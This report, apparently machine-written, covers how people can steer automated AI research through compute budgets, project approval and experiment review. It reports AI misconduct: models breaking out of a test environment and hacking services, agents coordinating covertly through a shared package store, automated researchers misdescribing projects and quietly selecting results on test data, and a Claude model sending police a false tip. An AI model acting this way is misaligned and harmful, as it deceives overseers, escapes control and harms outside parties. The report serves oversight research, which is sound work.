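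The second number can exceed the number of agents because it describes how likely two agents are to choose the same project. If two agents choose independently and evenly from 60 projects, they have a 1 in 60 chance of choosing the same one. There are 7,140 pairs among 120 agents, so about 119 pairs would match on average. With 890 projects, about eight would.

An agent using the draw follows these steps:

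1. Divide the field into five to ten options and list two or three example projects under each.
2. Give each option a weight for how much promising work it contains, without marking it down for being popular.
3. Pick one option with a real random number generator.
4. Repeat within that option until what remains is a single question that a first experiment could test.

Agents that listed their options and then took their favourite didn't clearly spread out, so the benefit came from the randomness. The agents' judgement still affects the draw, because they set the weights. But a draw will sometimes send an agent to a project that it considers second-rate, and the researchers couldn't measure how this affects the quality of the research. Their results therefore show that the remedy reduces duplication, but not that it produces better research. Some duplication is also valuable. Research City's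 labs found that the case for growth was shaky because several of them tested the same claim.

Asking agents to pick "at random" in their heads may not be enough to spread out their choices. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) describes an exploratory experiment in which groups of GPT-6 Sol agents shared a note. The groups spread their choices less well when the agents reasoned before choosing, unless each agent also had a private identifier. Presumably, reasoning from the same text led them to the same answer.

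A random draw can't select a project that no agent thinks to list. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) records 13 development runs of a system that chooses its own questions, and the wording of the instructions had a large effect on the list. When the developers described the intended readers as future research agents, Claude Opus 5.5 produced 19 candidate studies in one run, 16 of them about language models' behaviour or research practice. When the intended readers were human researchers and practitioners, a run of another model produced 11 candidates on computer systems and none on AI or research practice. If 1,000 agents received the first set of instructions, a random draw would spread them across a narrow range of topics. A person can fix that by reserving a minimum share of the compute for the missing direction.

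Companies that control the compute also don't have to persuade agents to use a draw. They could run the draw themselves and give the budget to whichever project came up. Averroes Labs tried persuasion, testing about 50 versions of a letter of advice on roughly 5,300 agents that were searching for a research direction. Changing only the title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that ran the draw from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16, but none of 221 OpenAI agents doing a literature review opened the letter.

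### Where the compute goes when people close a direction

OpenAI's response to its July security incident is the best-documented case of a company changing its compute allocation under pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions.

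Other work continued during the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Smaller runs went ahead to test the safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour.

OpenAI also had to decide which work to move into its newly secured environments first, and it chose safety and alignment. When secure capacity is scarce, the order of the moves determines which teams can use compute, because a team still waiting has none it can use, however large its nominal share. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the processors running Astra-class reinforcement learning were testing safety and security improvements.

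On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities and restricted the model to higher-security environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculates that the rise offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages are enough to work out the relative sizes. If A is the initial Astra-class allocation and O is the initial allocation to other models, then

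0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so O ≈ 2.9 × A.

Setting the Astra-class allocation to 100 gives:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 | −59 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 | +50 |
| Total | 393 | 384 | −9 |

Total compute fell by only about 2%, while Astra's share dropped from roughly 25% to 11%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* described the compute as having moved rather than stopped, at a company that wanted the restriction to work.

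The restriction was meant to keep a risky model out of insecure environments, and the figures give no evidence that it failed. They do suggest that restricting Astra did not slow OpenAI's research as a whole. Processors are expensive and researchers have other uses for them, so closing one direction of research moves work to the others unless somebody also caps total compute.

The effect could be stronger with research agents, which always have more proposals ready. If the invented company suspended its training-methods direction, that would free up 2,500 GPU-hours a week, and agents in the other three directions could claim them immediately. The people in charge would need to decide in the same meeting whether those hours go to alignment, stay in reserve or go unused.

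One week at one company can't show how large this effect usually is. The figures cover only the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, so compute may also have moved to or from other work. The July shutdown had already cut training sharply, so some of the 17.2% rise may have been other projects recovering, which would have happened without the Astra restriction. OpenAI's explanation is based on the pattern in the data and on anecdotes from researchers who found other uses for the compute. GPU allocation also measures effort rather than progress, so if the displaced researchers moved to their second-best projects, progress could have slowed by much more than 2%.

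### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI made a much simpler allocation decision in July 2023, when it created a team called Superalignment to work on controlling highly capable AI. It pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The pledge set a minimum for a research direction that might otherwise have lost out to products.

In May 2024, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received that share, citing people familiar with its work. Quartz relayed reports that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. By then, both of the team's leaders had resigned and the company had disbanded it. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. These accounts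 all suggest that the team received less computing power than promised, but they rest on press reporting, and OpenAI published no record of use to check them against.

The pledge would have been hard to check even with good records. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed quantity, though many people understood it as a fifth of the company's total compute. If that total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be a tenth of the total in 2024 and a fortieth in 2026. The four-year period also made a shortfall harder to establish, because a team that had received very little after ten months could, in principle, still have received the rest later.

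A floor of 1,500 GPU-hours a week avoids both problems, because anyone with access to the records can see by Monday whether alignment research got those hours. But someone still has to decide what counts as alignment research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably could be alignment research or product development, and a company could meet its floor by relabeling work it was going to do anyway. Agents could do the same if a direction's label determined whether their proposals got compute.

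### Compute that nobody approved

People can also use allocation records to find work that shouldn't be happening. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends safeguards for AI companies, based on a two-day workshop with 20 experts. One is that, by the time agents automate most internal research, developers should be able to detect their own agents seriously misusing compute, such as by starting unauthorised training runs or using large amounts of inference to find ways around oversight. The paper also suggests compute limits on experiments and a plan to restrict suspicious agents and shut them down if necessary.

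They don't prescribe a method, but bookkeeping is an obvious one. If every job must belong to an approved project, the hours the processors worked should match the hours charged to projects. Suppose the invented company's machines logged 10,000 GPU-hours last week and its projects account for 9,600. Somebody should find out what used the other 400. This check takes little human time and works best on large training runs, which are hard to hide in the total.

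Steering by dividing up the compute depends on records that the agents can't alter, and the July incident shows that agents can compromise the infrastructure a research programme runs on. Clymer and colleagues accordingly want detection tools that work even when agents are actively trying to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy. Asaria and colleagues think that agents asked to improve Research City could rewrite its calls, invitations and review criteria, which are all text, but couldn't change the size of the compute pool. They conclude that the pool is the natural place for human control. That likewise holds only while the agents can't change the limit on the pool.

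Accounting for compute does not catch every error in the research. In one Research City project, an agent looked through the jobs running on the shared system, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. The paper would have been wrong even if every processor-hour had a legitimate owner. Budgets are also a weak guide to the quality of the research they fund. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a twelve-week study in which people at 35 laboratories set their agents' hardware, budgets and topics but were supposed to leave the coding and writing alone. The agents produced 936 studies, with few new ideas among them.

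Some of the most consequential work uses hardly any compute. Asaria and colleagues recount that during the July incident, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations turned a shared store of software packages into a message board and used it to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face. Posting messages takes almost no processor time, and the agents were already running inside the company's own evaluations. In an ordinary research programme, an agent could rewrite a grader using less compute than a single experiment, and the new grader would then influence the next thousand experiments.

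## What does approving new projects catch and miss?

A compute budget limits how much work agents can do in a research direction but lets them choose the projects. At a project gate, a person makes that choice by approving or refusing each proposal. The invented programme's agents submit 40 proposals a week. Refusing one prevents every experiment it would have led to, so the gate is an efficient place to stop bad work, provided people can recognise it from a proposal.

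### What happens at the gate

A proposal has to tell the reader what the agent wants to find out, how, at what cost, what would count as success and what could go wrong. Suppose an agent in the cheaper-inference direction submits this one:

| Part | What the agent writes | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can our model keep its working memory of a long document in half the space? | Whether the company needs the answer, and whether somebody already has it |
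| Method | Compare three compression schemes with the current system and the best published scheme | Whether the comparison is fair and the data exist |
| Cost | 25 experiments, 250 GPU-hours | Whether the estimate is realistic |
| Success criterion | Half the memory, with accuracy down by less than 0.5 points across five random seeds | Whether an agent could meet it without answering the question |
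| Hazards | The project edits code that the monitoring system also uses | Whether the work needs isolation or a second approval |

Someone who knows the research direction's priorities can judge a proposed project's question and cost, but judging its hazards may require a security specialist. The reviewer approves the project, changes it (for example, by adding a baseline or halving the budget), or refuses it. The decision binds the agents only if the system withholds compute from unapproved projects.

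Fei and colleagues built a gate like this into their copper–zinc study. During the debate that produced the proposals, each AI model had to assess every rival proposal and either cite support for its claims or mark them as unverified. After the opening round, it could contribute only new points. A person then chose one of the proposals that passed the system's screening and approved the detailed plan. The plan had to specify the variables and their ranges, what the agents would measure, and the thresholds for judging the results.

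The agents began with alloys that were mostly copper, and they needed a person's approval again before extending the study to alloys that were mostly zinc. Asking again made sense because the extension was closer to a new project than to a change of settings.

Approving the plan did not prevent the inconsistent numerical grids or the mistaken claim about formate. A careful reader of the plan might have asked about the grids, but the claim about formate came from interpreting results that did not exist when the person approved the plan.

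### The arithmetic of screening

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) starts from the fact that people who screen projects reject some good ones and accept some bad ones. How often an organisation makes each mistake depends partly on how it arranges its decision-makers. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, any one of several decision-makers can approve it.

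When most proposals are bad, a reader who judges four in five correctly can still approve more bad ones than good ones. Suppose 10% of proposals are good, and the reader approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 proposals, the reader approves 8 of the 10 good ones and 18 of the 90 bad ones, so only 31% of the 26 approved proposals are good.

Adding readers whose mistakes are independent gives these results:

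| Arrangement | Approved, out of 100 | Share of approved that are good | Share of good projects lost | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 26 | 31% | 20% | 100 |
| Two readers, both must approve | 10 | 64% | 36% | 126 |
| Two readers, either can approve | 42 | 23% | 4% | 174 |
| Three readers, majority decides | 18 | 49% | 10% | 232 |

The last column assumes that nobody reads a proposal once its outcome is decided. When two readers must approve a proposal in turn, for example, the second reads only the 26 that the first approved.

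Requiring both approvals suits projects that are expensive or dangerous, because it removes most of the bad ones. It would be a poor rule for cheap exploratory work, where losing over a third of the good ideas does more harm than running some useless experiments. A majority of three makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reader but needs more than twice the reading. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), by the same two economists, weighs the gains from more extensive evaluation against its cost.

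The benefit of a second approval shrinks quickly when the readers make the same mistakes. If the second reader errs on exactly the same proposals as the first, the pair approves the same 26 projects as the first would alone, and 31% of them are good. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the pair approves 18, of which 40% are good. Two people who read the same agent-written summary could easily share errors, because neither sees what the summary omits. Having one of them work from the plan and the data sources instead would probably help more than adding a third reader of the summary.

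### How well can people judge an idea in advance?

The 80% in this arithmetic is a generous assumption. Researchers have tested how well people judge AI research ideas before anyone tries them, with discouraging results.

#### Ratings before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea to carry out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. They could adjust experimental details but not the core method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas had come from then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. Other reviewers had already rated the same ideas on paper, so the study could compare scores before and after, on a scale of 1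 to 10:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, overall score | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas, overall score | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The AI ideas looked better before anyone tried them but ended up slightly behind afterward. The final difference between the two groups could be chance in an analysis that counts each idea once.

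For a gate, it matters more whether the highly rated ideas turned out to be the good ones, and mostly they didn't. The correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so the proposals that most excited reviewers tended to get lower excitement scores afterward. These figures are imprecise because there were so few ideas. A true correlation of 0.3 between overall scores would still fit the data, but even that would make for a weak gate.

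The reviewers' comments suggest why. Reviewers often assumed that a proposed method would work and rated how interesting that would be. Once they read the finished paper, they could see whether it had worked, and they also noticed missing baselines, odd metrics and high running costs that hardly anyone had raised at the proposal stage.

All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a model that is now very old. Current agents may well write proposals that succeed more often. It is less likely that human readers can now easily tell which proposals will succeed.

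#### Picking the winner of two

Approving projects doesn't require accurate scores if people can at least tell which of two ideas is better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this using results from published papers. Each question described two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper.

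Twenty-five experts in language research judged 45 pairs. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, slightly below chance. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but the researchers identified the best experts using the same 45 pairs, so that figure overstates their accuracy. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could search the literature, scored 64.4%.

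These percentages correspond to 22, 27 and 29 correct answers, so the system got two more pairs right than the best experts. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, which had no human comparison, it scored 77%.

Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. Five people voting by coin toss would do so 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps to form the majority. The experts probably shared some wrong intuitions, but fewer than the 75.1% figure alone might suggest.

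When the more mathematically complex idea in a pair was the worse one, the complexity often misled the human experts but not the trained system. An agent that writes proposals could therefore get more approvals by adding equations, without having better ideas, and a laboratory that rewarded its agents for approvals would encourage them to do this.

The system's advantage came from training on outcomes. Models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance even when they could search the literature. When the model was trained to write out its reasoning before answering, it also performed at about chance, so the version that predicted well gave no argument a person could check. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later assembled 11,488 pairs from 724 benchmark leaderboards and trained a much smaller model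 that gives reasons for its predictions.

#### What these accuracies would mean at a gate

The accuracy figures can be fed back into the screening arithmetic with one more assumption: that readers' impressions of proposals follow a bell curve, and the curve for good proposals sits somewhat higher than the one for bad proposals. A reader who approves 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones would then rank a random good proposal above a random bad one 88% of the time. Here is what happens with less accurate readers who also approve 26 proposals out of 100:

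| Chance of ranking a good proposal above a bad one | Comparable result in the study | Good projects approved, out of 10 | Share of approved that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Majority of experts | 2.6 | 10% |
| 60% | Best expert on each topic | 3.7 | 14% |
| 64% | Trained system, same pairs | 4.3 | 16% |
| 77% | Trained system, full test | 6.1 | 23% |
| 88% | No result this high | 8.0 | 31% |

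A gate in the top row is no better than choosing proposals at random. It saves compute, but so would running a random quarter of the proposals. The comparison may be unfair to the experts, because the 45 pairs came from a deliberately difficult part of the test and a gate will also receive some obviously bad proposals. But all the pairs came from published papers, so the test provides little evidence about ideas that failed so completely that nobody wrote them up.

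#### Choosing the next experiment

AI systems have become very good at choosing experiments, a skill related to judging which projects to approve. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. Participants chose the experiments and a separate coding agent ran them, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

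Every participant received a problem someone else had chosen. The result therefore supports letting agents decide what to try next within an approved project, but it doesn't show that they can decide which projects deserve approval. Jaffe and Sherburn say they didn't measure the ability to choose problems worth solving.

They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. To make the errors comparable, they divided each one by the typical change between consecutive scores in the same run. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. Because repeats of the same experiment vary randomly, the lowest achievable error is at least about 0.21. The best models have closed around half of the gap between these two figures and, on the current trend, would close 90% of it in late 2030.

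The models in this test could see the earlier experiments in a run and their scores, but a person deciding whether to approve a new project usually has no results to look at. Releasing the project's compute in stages would give that person some early results, though these can mislead.

#### Using the gate for what people can see

A gate is therefore a poor way to choose the best among feasible proposals. It works better for finding faults already visible in a proposal. In the study by Si and colleagues, one AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist, and another included a baseline that nobody can run on a model whose internals are hidden. Six AI proposals called for human evaluation of the output, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One idea was so vague that the organisers dropped the project. A reader who asks whether the data exist and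 the budget covers the work could catch all of these in a few minutes.

In the invented programme, reviewers could reject proposals with faults like these, along with any that answer questions the company doesn't have. If the remaining proposals exceed the budget, choosing among them at random would work almost as well as ranking them by expected success, and it would stop one reviewer's taste from shaping the agenda.

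A gate's mistakes are also hard to learn from, because the company sees when an approved project fails but not when a refused one would have worked. It could find out by spending some of its compute reserve on running refused proposals. With the 80% and 20% reader, though, only about one refused proposal in 37 is good, so running three a week would turn up one wrongly refused project roughly every three months.

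### Restricting the kinds of project

People who approve projects also can't see the proposals that an agent considered and left out. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies a similar problem in economics, in which a principal lets an agent with different goals choose a project. The principal can examine the chosen project but doesn't know which others were available. The principal's main tool is a rule, announced in advance, about which projects the agent may choose.

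A principal can sometimes do better by forbidding some projects that would benefit it. The 2008 working-paper version by Armstrong and Vickers illustrates this with company mergers. A regulator cares about the total benefit to companies and consumers, while a company cares about its own profit. If the regulator allows any merger with a positive total benefit, the company picks the most profitable of these. If the regulator allows only mergers that leave consumers no worse off, the company may have to switch to a less profitable merger that is better overall.

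The same logic applies to research agents that favour whatever raises their score. Suppose an agent has two projects available:

- Project A would raise the agent's benchmark score by 9 and is worth 2 to the company.
- Project B would raise the score by 5 and is worth 6 to the company.

If the company approves anything with a positive value, the agent proposes A and the company gets 2. If it approves only projects worth at least 4, the agent proposes B and the company gets 6. But if the agent has only A, this stricter rule leaves the company with nothing. If p is the chance that the agent also has a project like B, the strict rule yields 6p on average and the lenient rule yields 2, so the strict rule is better whenever p is above one third.

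Research agents can produce ideas easily, which favours a strict rule. If each idea has a 10% chance of being like B, an agent with four ideas has a 34% chance of having at least one like B. People should also set the rule before they see the proposals. Once A has been proposed, refusing it looks like giving up a gain of 2 for nothing in return, and a reader who judges each proposal on its merits will keep approving projects like A.

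Armstrong and Vickers also analyse agents that have to work to find projects. Too strict a rule discourages them from searching, so the principal may do best to permit some projects that are bad for it. Similarly, a laboratory that trains its agents on approvals could leave them little to learn from if it refuses nearly everything.

The model assumes that the principal knows as much as the agent about the chosen project's value, at least on average. The forecasting studies suggest that people who approve research projects don't. They can't reliably enforce "worth at least 4", but they can enforce rules about features visible in a proposal. The company might permit only projects that test their method on a second family of models, or that include the strongest published baseline. Such rules would exclude many projects like A as long as the visible feature correlates with real value.

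### Proposals that never reach the gate

A rule can push agents towards the better options they have already thought of, but it can't add new ones. Agents also do a lot of filtering before a person sees anything. *NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent for spatial data science, the analysis of data tied to places. The agent pauses for human decisions at nine points, including after it generates ideas. In one project, on predicting crime rates in Atlanta, it generated twelve ideas, kept six based on feasibility and novelty, merged the top three into one proposal, and refined that proposal before the researcher approved it.

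The researcher had set the topic and could have refused the package. But before the researcher approved it, the agent had discarded half of its ideas and turned the best of the rest into that single package. When a person approves a package like that, the agent still makes most of the choice.

The agent's own scores for the proposal would not have helped much either. In its refinement stage, the agent gave the idea 8.95 out of 10. In its review stage, after the experiments, it gave the work 5.0, then 6.5 after making corrections. The two stages judged different things, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the drop resembles what happened to the AI ideas that human reviewers rated.

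Another *NORA* project shows that a gap in the data can be hard to spot in a proposal. The agent was estimating the height of ground floors in a New Jersey coastal town from street photographs, and it took its list of buildings from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map. The map was missing many of the town's buildings, which affected every later statistic, and the agent didn't notice. A local planner might have, but "buildings from OpenStreetMap" looks reasonable in a proposal.

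Asking to see the discarded ideas, with a line on why each was dropped, would let a person reverse the agent's filtering, but it would not reveal ideas the agent never had. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, an AI judge examined 540 of the models' submissions and found that most either tuned an existing recipe or combined published components. None contained a major component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so asking people for ideas doesn't guarantee originality. It does bring in subjects the agents would not have raised, even though human ideas gave Anthropic's automated researchers no clear advantage on problems that people had already chosen.

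### Enforcing limits on what agents may study

Some projects should not go ahead, however well they might turn out. A company might forbid research on biological weapons, training on customers' private data, or anything that weakens the system that monitors its agents. Reviewers can apply such limits by understanding what a project involves, without predicting its results, so people's poor record at forecasting is a much weaker objection to this use of project approval.

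Approval works best when the agent can't proceed without something the person controls, because the agent then can't ignore the person's decision. Zhou and colleagues required human authorisation before their agent could use password-protected data or make very large downloads. In the Atlanta project, the researcher had to supply the access key for the census data the agent needed. In the New Jersey project, the researcher refused the agent's request for a key to an outside source of elevation data and told it to use figures that came with the photographs.

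The system also barred the agent from substituting synthetic data without explicit approval. When the agent failed to download Atlanta's police records, it reported the gap, and the researcher provided the official file. The agent followed the rule in this one case, but there is no sign that it had any incentive to break it.

An agent that does have such an incentive could misdescribe its project, as a few of Anthropic's automated researchers did. An approval process that relies on the agent's own account of the hazards is vulnerable to the same deception. Reviewers can make this harder by comparing the description with the data, tools and permissions the project requests. For example, they could question a request to edit the monitoring system's alert rules if the project is described as a study of memory compression, which has no obvious need for that access.

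Projects can also change after approval. Changes of plan improved the copper–zinc study, so an approval process has to allow such changes without letting an approved project turn into a forbidden one. One way is to approve each project with set boundaries, such as which models it may train and which data it may use, and to require a new decision when the agents want to cross them.

Several harmless projects can add up to something nobody would have approved. One might collect examples of successful cyberattacks to train a detector, another might build a way to score attacks, and a third might develop a method for training models to improve on any given score. Together, they supply most of what an agent would need to train an attacker. A reviewer who sees one proposal at a time will miss this, so somebody needs to look at the approved projects together.

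Other proposals are hazardous for good reasons. For example, an alignment team may want to train a model to deceive people in order to test methods of detecting deception. Rejecting the project would lose useful safety research, so it is often better to require changes, such as running the model in an isolated environment and deleting it afterwards.

The case for using project approval to enforce limits is stronger than the case for using it to predict success, but it rests mainly on reasoning and a few examples. None of these studies measured how often people spot a forbidden project among many ordinary ones, and someone who reads 40 proposals a week may start approving them out of habit.

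### Human approval for AI that improves AI

In 2024, an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, met in Beijing and called for a red line that would apply to much of AI research. According to Clymer and colleagues, the red line was that no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. They add that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear".

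The wording doesn't specify what a person has to approve. Nearly everything in the invented programme is an attempt by AI agents to improve AI systems. Its managers could approve one brief a year, 40 proposals a week or 1,000 experiments a week. Each would be explicit human approval, but they differ greatly in how much the person would know about the agents' plans. The word "assistance" is also unclear, since supplying the processors might count.

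Clymer and colleagues don't set out a test for approval, but the first of their four recommended safeguards comes closest. In it, they ask developers to understand thoroughly how their AI systems are trained and tested, and why anyone should think them safe, even as agents automate that work. They also ask developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without compelling grounds for trusting those systems.

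At a project gate, this would rule out approving a safety-critical training run based on an agent's summary alone. The approver would need to know what the run is meant to change in the model, which tests could reveal an unwanted change, and who or what will run them. They would also need the power to refuse. Approval is a formality if agents can start the run anyway, or if a refusal just sends the project to a more accommodating manager.

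A company that approves its own projects also has a commercial interest in saying yes. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from systems they use only internally. An outside body could then act on a project that the company had approved.

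## What does reviewing each experiment catch and miss?

Suppose somebody in the invented programme approves the memory-compression project, in which the agent will compare three compression schemes with the current system and the best published one. Over 25 experiments, the agent still has to decide which documents to test on, how long to tune each scheme, how to score a half-right answer and which runs to report. Any of these choices could reverse the result, and the person who approved the project saw none of them.

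Reviewing each experiment lets people check such choices, but they have to read plans, code and logs. They can do this before, during or after the run, and the timing determines what they can still prevent.

### Faults hidden in the details

A project can have a sensible proposal and a convincing final report while containing any of these faults:

| Fault | Example from the memory-compression project | Where a reviewer could find it |
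|---|---|---|
| Data leakage (information from the test gets into training or tuning) | The agent tunes a scheme on the documents it later uses for the test | The code that loads the data |
| Changed metric | The plan calls for exact answers, but the code also accepts answers with a similar meaning | The scoring code, next to the plan |
| Unfair baseline | The agent tunes its own scheme over 20 runs and leaves the published one on default settings | The settings and logs for both schemes |
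| Selective reporting | The agent runs ten random seeds and reports the best five | The full list of runs |
| Code that does not implement the idea | A bug turns compression off for long documents, so accuracy hardly falls | The code, or the memory actually used |

Software tests often miss code that contradicts a project's documentation. For *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues made 500 small changes to software projects. Each change contradicted the project's written documentation, yet all the existing tests still passed. They give the example of code that replaces exact matching with a looser comparison of meaning, so that an evaluation score no longer measures what its readers think it does.

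Some reasonable choices still need a person's attention. For example, an agent might drop incomplete records to get its analysis to run, and so change the population the analysis describes.

### Two research systems under test

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for faults of this kind in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a research task and produce a finished paper. The task was to classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. The researchers invented it so that the underlying models couldn't have seen it in training.

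One check for leakage gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a method that hadn't seen the test answers could score only about 80% or 70%. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit in one of 20 runs, by one point. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. Neither system had looked at the test answers. In the suspicious runs, they had used a smaller sample of the data or made up a new dataset, and the finished papers did not always mention it.

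The researchers also offered each system 20 benchmarks and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, even though the researchers shuffled the list every time. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best existing score on each benchmark, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't. An easy benchmark can make a weak method look strong, as an unfair baseline does.

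The instructions named two equally valid metrics. When the first one listed was accuracy weighted towards strings with many different shapes, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs. When the order was reversed, it reported both in 17 of 20. In 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported neither and used its own measures instead. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system was choosing the metric that made its results look better. Even so, a person comparing several of these papers could easily be comparing different quantities.

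The most serious fault was in how the systems chose which results to keep. Researchers normally use validation data to choose between versions of a method, and save the test data for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate results, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choice after the swap.

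| | Chose the candidate with the best validation score | Chose the candidate with the worst validation score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original scores | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory, swapped scores | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original scores | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, swapped scores | 31.5% | 49% |

A paper that reports only the winner therefore overstates how well the method would do on new data.

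Both systems ran on models that are now old, and current agents may well make fewer careless substitutions. But a better model wouldn't necessarily fix the selection problem, because the step that chose the winner could see the test scores. People would have to redesign the system to hide the scores from that step.

### What logs and code add to the paper

Luo and colleagues then measured how much easier these faults are to find with the full record. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. An AI reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged every project from the paper alone and also from the paper with the logs and code.

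| Fault | Correct judgements, paper alone | Correct judgements, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the reviewer learned almost nothing from the papers. Detection of leakage improved the most, probably because the code shows directly which data go where.

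The study had no human reviewers, so it didn't measure how many of these faults a person would find. The researchers also planted some of the faults, because leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, and a planted fault may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one. The conclusion that reviewers need more than the paper still seems safe, because a paper that never mentions the discarded runs gives any reader little evidence to work from.

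Logs and code did not make the reviewer reliable. It caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. In a real programme, fewer than half of the experiments would presumably be faulty, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. If 100 of the invented programme's 1,000 weekly experiments had one of these faults, a reviewer with the same error rates would produce:

| | Faulty experiments flagged | Sound experiments flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
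|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 47 | 399 | 11% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78 | 270 | 22% |

With the paper alone, a flagged experiment would be hardly more likely to have a real problem than one picked at random. The full record would double that likelihood, but somebody would still have to clear 270 false alarms a week.

### Before the run

Before a run, a reviewer can inspect the plan, code, data and permissions, and correct a fault while that is still easy. In the memory-compression project, the reviewer would check that the test documents are separate from the tuning documents, and that the published scheme gets as much tuning as the agent's own. The reviewer should also look for decisions the plan leaves open. Sun and colleagues point out that an unstated rule for scoring unanswered questions can reverse a ranking of models.

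Permissions matter most when a run can affect something outside the laboratory. If an agent sends a message to a stranger, the company can't take it back the way it can throw away a bad result.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency involved.

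In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip from a supposed witness. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The instructions did forbid logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive.

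The tip ended up as spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, more than ten weeks later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until the company told them on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

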